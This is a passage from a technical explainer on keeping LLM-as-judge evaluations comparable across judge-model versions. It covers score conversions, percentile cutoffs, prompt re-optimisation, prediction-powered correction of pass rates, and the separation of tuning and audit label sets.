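The Gemma upgrade had this problem. Zhang and Yang fitted five conversions on 40 anchors and used them to predict the new version's scores for other proposals. The unconverted old scores had an average error of 1.01 points, and all five conversions increased it, to between 1.20 and 1.37. The new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, so a shift that reduced the error at one end of the scale increased it at the other. The anchors also contributed to the error, because Gemma 3 had scored them all between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to show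 how the rest of the scale should change.

Even a straight line fitted to the full pool reduced the variation in the gap between versions by less than 8% for both Qwen and Gemma. Much of Qwen's variation was noise between runs, which no conversion could remove. Gemma's was mostly a real difference between the versions, since a second run largely reproduced the gaps on individual proposals.

Re-scoring avoids the problem if the team has saved the old outputs, and the team may not need to re-score all of them. A simulation with the Qwen judges tested how well partial re-scoring could reproduce the shortlist that the new version would choose after scoring everything. When only the anchors had new scores, the shortlist was 78% right, or 83% if the remaining old scores were converted. With 80 to 150 proposals re-scored and a statistical model estimating the rest, it was 90% to 94% right. A team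 that doesn't need to compare new results with old ones can skip re-scoring and start a new series on the day of the switch.

### A separate cutoff for each version

Telling two versions of a judge what share of items to pass does not make their pass rates match. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo told the judges that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and asked them to rate accordingly. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

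Guo had more success with percentile cutoffs, which use each version's own estimate of where a paper ranks among all submissions. Each version "accepts" the 30% of papers it ranked highest.

| | Opus 4.6 and 5.5 (56 papers) | Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Hydrogen (60 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, original ratings | 57% | 45% |
| Same verdict, percentile cutoffs | 83% | 83% |
| Expected if each chose 30% at random | 58% | 58% |

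The cutoffs did not measurably improve agreement with human reviewers. Guo measured agreement by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of human-accepted papers that the judge accepts and the share of human-rejected papers that it rejects. A coin toss would score 0.50. The original ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.67. The cutoffs changed these scores by −0.07 to +0.03, and every interval included zero. Human reviewers had accepted only 12 papers in one set and 15 in the other, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Guo has registered a further test against ICLR's final decisions.

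A fixed 30% quota also keeps the pass rate at 30% however good or bad the product becomes, so a team can't use that rate to monitor the product. The team can avoid this by choosing each judge version's cutoff on the anchors and then applying it unchanged to live items.

### Re-optimising the prompt

Instead of adjusting the scores, a team can rewrite the judge's prompt until its verdicts agree with people's again. Kleinkop and colleagues automate this with PromptOps, a system that collects human scores, decides when to act, and uses optimisation algorithms to propose new instructions, rubrics or examples. They tested it on streams of 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations, which the judge rated from 1 to 5. After item 214, they abruptly changed the mix of high- and low-scoring items. The judge's model stayed the same, so the experiment did not test how well PromptOps works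 when the model is replaced.

Re-optimisation recovered part of the lost agreement. On one type of stream, the method with the best final result for Gemma 4 as the judge had an error 59% below that of the original prompt before the change, 31% below just afterwards and 51% below by the end. For GPT-5.4 nano on that type of stream, the method with the best final result went from 58% below to 7%, then recovered to 34%. With results pooled over all streams, all 12 combinations of judge and method ended with a smaller error than the original prompt, but only two exceeded the advantage they had before the change.

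Optimising again could also make things worse at first. On another type of stream, a method that rewrites only the rubric had an average error of 0.36 points before the change and 1.10 just after it. After the next round of optimisation, the error rose to 1.33, more than twice that of the original prompt, before falling to 0.44 at the end. This may be because PromptOps, by default, compares candidate prompts on items from the previous round, and in the first round after the change those items all came from before it.

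The process used a lot of computation. In tests without drift, one of the best methods for Gemma 4 used about 18.7 million tokens, and a larger version used 26.3 million without doing better. Human labels would probably cost more than the computation, because the experiment supplied a human score for every item immediately. When the system optimised sooner, in response to errors on the latest 20 items instead of on a fixed schedule, the overall error fell from 0.59 to 0.49 for one method and from 0.53 to 0.47 for another, but this required more rounds of optimisation.

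A team with a new model may have to search for a suitable method again, because only two of 23 configurations offered an efficient balance of error and cost for both judges. Rewriting the prompt also creates a new judge version, so the team has to run the compatibility test before comparing new scores with old ones.

### Correcting an average with human labels

If the team only needs an average, such as a product's pass rate, it can leave the judge as it is and correct the result. Prediction-powered inference does this with a random sample of current items that people have labelled. With h for the human label and j for the judge's score,

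corrected average = judge's average on all items + mean of (h − j) on the labelled sample

Suppose version B from the earlier example passes 37% of 10,000 live items. People label a random 200 of them and pass 100, while the judge passes 74 of the same 200. The mean difference is 26 / 200 = 0.13, so the corrected pass rate is 0.37 + 0.13 = 0.50. Its standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for an estimate based only on the 200 human labels. Without the judge, the team would need about 360 human labels for the same precision.

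A second method uses the judge's error rates. If the judge accepts a share t of the items that humans pass and a share f of those they fail,

corrected pass rate = (judged pass rate − f) / (t − f)

For version B, t is 0.72 and f is 0.02, so the result is again (0.37 − 0.02) / 0.70 = 0.50.

The team has to re-estimate the correction for each judge version. Version A's pass rate matched the human rate, so its mean difference was zero, and using that value for version B would leave the estimate at 37%. Using version A's error rates, 0.85 and 0.15, would give (0.37 − 0.15) / 0.70, or about 31%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected figure. A new product version can also make old error rates wrong, as Li found with coding agents.

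Prediction-powered inference needs labels for a random sample of current items, or for a sample with known selection probabilities and matching weights. The error-rate method can use a balanced anchor set, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on live items as on that set. The error-rate method also becomes unstable when the judge passes good items only slightly more often than bad ones. If t − f is 0.10, a one-point error in the judged pass rate becomes a ten-point error in the result. Neither method corrects individual verdicts, so a judge that decides which answers users see will keep making the same mistakes.

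### Separate tuning and audit sets

All these repairs use human labels, and if a team uses the same anchors to make a repair and to test it, the result will look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each with a true agreement of 0.85, on the same 200 anchors. Some will score higher by chance, and if their errors are independent, the best will score about 0.90 on average. The team will think it has gained five points. When it later labels fresh items and finds an agreement of 0.85, it will think the judge has drifted.

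Teams usually divide the labelled items into a tuning set and an audit set. They use the tuning set to edit prompts, choose examples, fit conversions and set cutoffs, and score the audit set only to check the finished version. Kleinkop and colleagues separated their data this way, choosing the settings of their optimisation algorithms on 49 conversation turns that did not appear in the main tests. Guo also fitted percentile cutoffs on one sample of papers and applied them to another. Agreement between versions still rose by 23 points for Opus and 32 for Gemini, slightly less than when each version selected its top 30% of the papers being tested.

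Dividing a small set makes estimates from both parts less precise. The standard error of an agreement of 0.85 is 2.5 points with 200 labelled items and 3.6 with 100. For a simple conversion, the team can avoid some of this loss by cross-fitting, which means fitting the conversion on one half, testing it on the other, then swapping the halves. Zhang and Yang did this with 200 random splits of their 48 anchors for the GPT pair. Agreement between the versions on which proposals pass rose from 88% to 91%, and calibration helped or made no difference in 89% of splits.

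Cross-fitting doesn't help when people edit the prompt, because they can't forget the items they have seen. An audit set also loses its independence if the team keeps revising the judge in response to the audit results. After using an audit item to guide a revision, the team should move it to the tuning set and label a new item to replace it.
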